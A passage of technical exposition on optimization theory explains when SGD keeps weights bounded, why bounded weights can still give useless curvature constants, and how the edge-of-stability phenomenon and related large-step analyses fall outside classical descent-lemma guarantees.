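This reply does not work for theorems about limit points, such as those of Davis and colleagues and of Bolte and Pauwels, because these theorems require the weights to stay bounded forever, and we cannot establish that from a finite record.

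### When staying inside is only probable

If SGD leaves a ball within T steps with probability at most δ₁, and the guarantee for SGD projected onto that ball fails with probability at most δ₂, then ordinary SGD satisfies the guarantee with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. Guarantees about the expected loss are harder to transfer, because the rare runs that leave the ball might have very large losses.

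Proving that SGD is likely to stay inside can require very small steps. In Terekhov's theorem, suppose the stochastic gradients have length at most 1, the outer ball has radius 1, r = 0.5 and r₀ = 0.3. For 10,000 steps and a total failure probability of 10%, the step size can be at most about 0.00004. The theorem then bounds the excess loss by 0.21, compared with at most 0.3 before training. With a million steps, the largest allowed step size and the bound on the excess loss are both ten times smaller.

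In some problems the weights are certain to stay inside the bounded region. In the earlier example with the losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)², each SGD step moves w to a weighted average of its old value and either 1 or −1, so a run that starts between −1 and 1 never leaves that interval. If Gaussian noise of the same variance replaced the random choice of example, w would eventually leave any interval. With η = 0.1, it would spend about 13 of every million steps outside the interval from −1 to 1. SGD on a finite training set can therefore keep the weights bounded even when a Gaussian model of its noise would not.

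### A settled norm with a large gradient

A bounded or constant weight norm does not imply a small gradient. In ImageNet runs by Zhang and colleagues with a learning rate of 0.1, for example, the gradient norm stayed at about 0.4 or more.

To guarantee a small gradient, the theorems require steps that are small enough for the curvature, as well as bounded weights. A large gradient that persists can therefore show that the step-size condition fails. Suppose full-batch gradient descent has step size η = 0.1, curvature bound β = 10 and an initial loss of 6.9, the loss from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes. By the classical bound, the gradient norm could stay above 0.4 for at most about 860 steps.

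The actual runs used SGD, for which the guarantee is weaker. If σ² bounds the variance of the stochastic gradient and η is at most 1/β, the average expected squared gradient over T steps is at most

2L(w₀)/(ηT) + ηβσ².

The second term does not shrink as T grows. With η = 1/β it equals σ², so a variance of 0.16 allows a gradient of length 0.4 indefinitely. The theorem would then apply to the run but would not guarantee a small gradient.

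### Constants that are too large to be useful

Even a correct bound on the weights can give a useless bound on the curvature. Consider a network that multiplies ten scalar weights, with loss L = ½(p − 1)², where p is their product. Suppose that no weight exceeds R in size. Each diagonal entry of the Hessian is the square of a product of nine weights, so it is at most R¹⁸. Each off-diagonal entry is (2p − 1) times a product of eight weights, so its size is at most (2R¹⁰ + 1)R⁸. Adding up a row gives an upper bound on the curvature:

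R¹⁸ + 9(2R¹⁰ + 1)R⁸ = 19R¹⁸ + 9R⁸.

The curvature reaches this bound when every weight has size R and the product is negative.

| Largest weight R | Largest curvature | Step sizes the descent lemma allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | below 0.07 |
| 1.1 | 125 | below 0.016 |
| 1.5 | 28,000 | below 0.00007 |
| 2 | 5 million | below 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 7.4 billion | below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With R = 2 and an initial loss of 0.5, the classical theorem guarantees a gradient below 0.01 only after about 50 billion steps. A bound on the weights is of little use here unless it is very tight.

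The descent lemma needs a bound only on the curvature along each step, so it would be enough to measure the curvature near the training path, even if it is higher elsewhere in the box. For example, if all ten weights start at 0.9, GD with small steps raises them together to 1, and the curvature along the way never exceeds 10. However, measurements on real networks undermine the argument that training avoids the regions of the box where curvature is highest.

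### The edge of stability

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that when full-batch GD trains a neural network, the largest curvature often rises to about 2/η. It then stays at or slightly above that value, while the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. They called this the edge of stability. The descent lemma guarantees progress only if the curvature is below 2/η, so it gives no guarantee for this part of training.

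Moderately reducing the step size η does not solve the problem. When η = 2/30, the threshold 2/η is 30. Halving η raises the threshold to 60, and the curvature typically keeps rising towards it. GD avoids the edge of stability only if η is so small that the curvature never reaches 2/η during the run.

Ahn and colleagues describe the same behaviour in terms of relative progress, the change in loss at one step divided by η‖∇L‖². For very small steps, relative progress is close to −1. On a quadratic loss it equals −1 + ηκ/2, where κ is the curvature in the direction of the step, so it reaches zero when κ = 2/η. In their experiments, relative progress oscillated near zero, and a similar measure of curvature along the step oscillated near 2/η.

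One of their examples shows how this can happen while the weights stay bounded. On the loss 20x² + y², the largest curvature is 40. With η = 2/39, just above the classical limit of 2/40, each step multiplies x by about −1.05 and GD diverges. Ahn and colleagues apply tanh to the whole loss, which flattens it far from the minimum without changing the curvature at the minimum. GD no longer diverges, but a short calculation shows that it can settle into a cycle with y = 0 and x alternating between about 0.089 and −0.089. The loss then stays at 0.16 and the gradient's length at 3.5, even though the minimum loss is zero.

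Projected GD on a ball that contains this cycle takes the same steps as ordinary GD, so the equivalence between the two algorithms still holds. But the classical theorem for projected GD also requires a step size below 2/β, so it gives no guarantee for either algorithm at the edge of stability.

Later theory explains parts of this behaviour without assuming a bound on the weights. Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee argued in 2022 that when GD becomes unstable along the direction of largest curvature, the third-order term of the loss pushes the curvature back down. Under their assumptions, GD approximately follows a projected path constrained to have curvature of at most 2/η. Chao Ma and colleagues instead attributed the behaviour to losses that grow more slowly than a quadratic near their minima, but Kumar gives a counterexample.

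Complete convergence proofs with large steps exist for simple models. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, study networks whose output is the sum of uᵢvᵢxᵢ over the input coordinates, which amounts to many two-weight networks trained on a shared error. They prove that GD and SGD reach zero training loss with step sizes that are not vanishingly small. The step size also affects which solution training finds. In their experiment with 20 examples and 30 inputs, only three of which mattered, larger steps improved SGD's performance on new data but worsened GD's. They found that these effects were strongest just below the step size at which training diverges. They consider a comparable analysis of two-layer ReLU networks currently out of reach, because even gradient flow on those networks is not fully understood.
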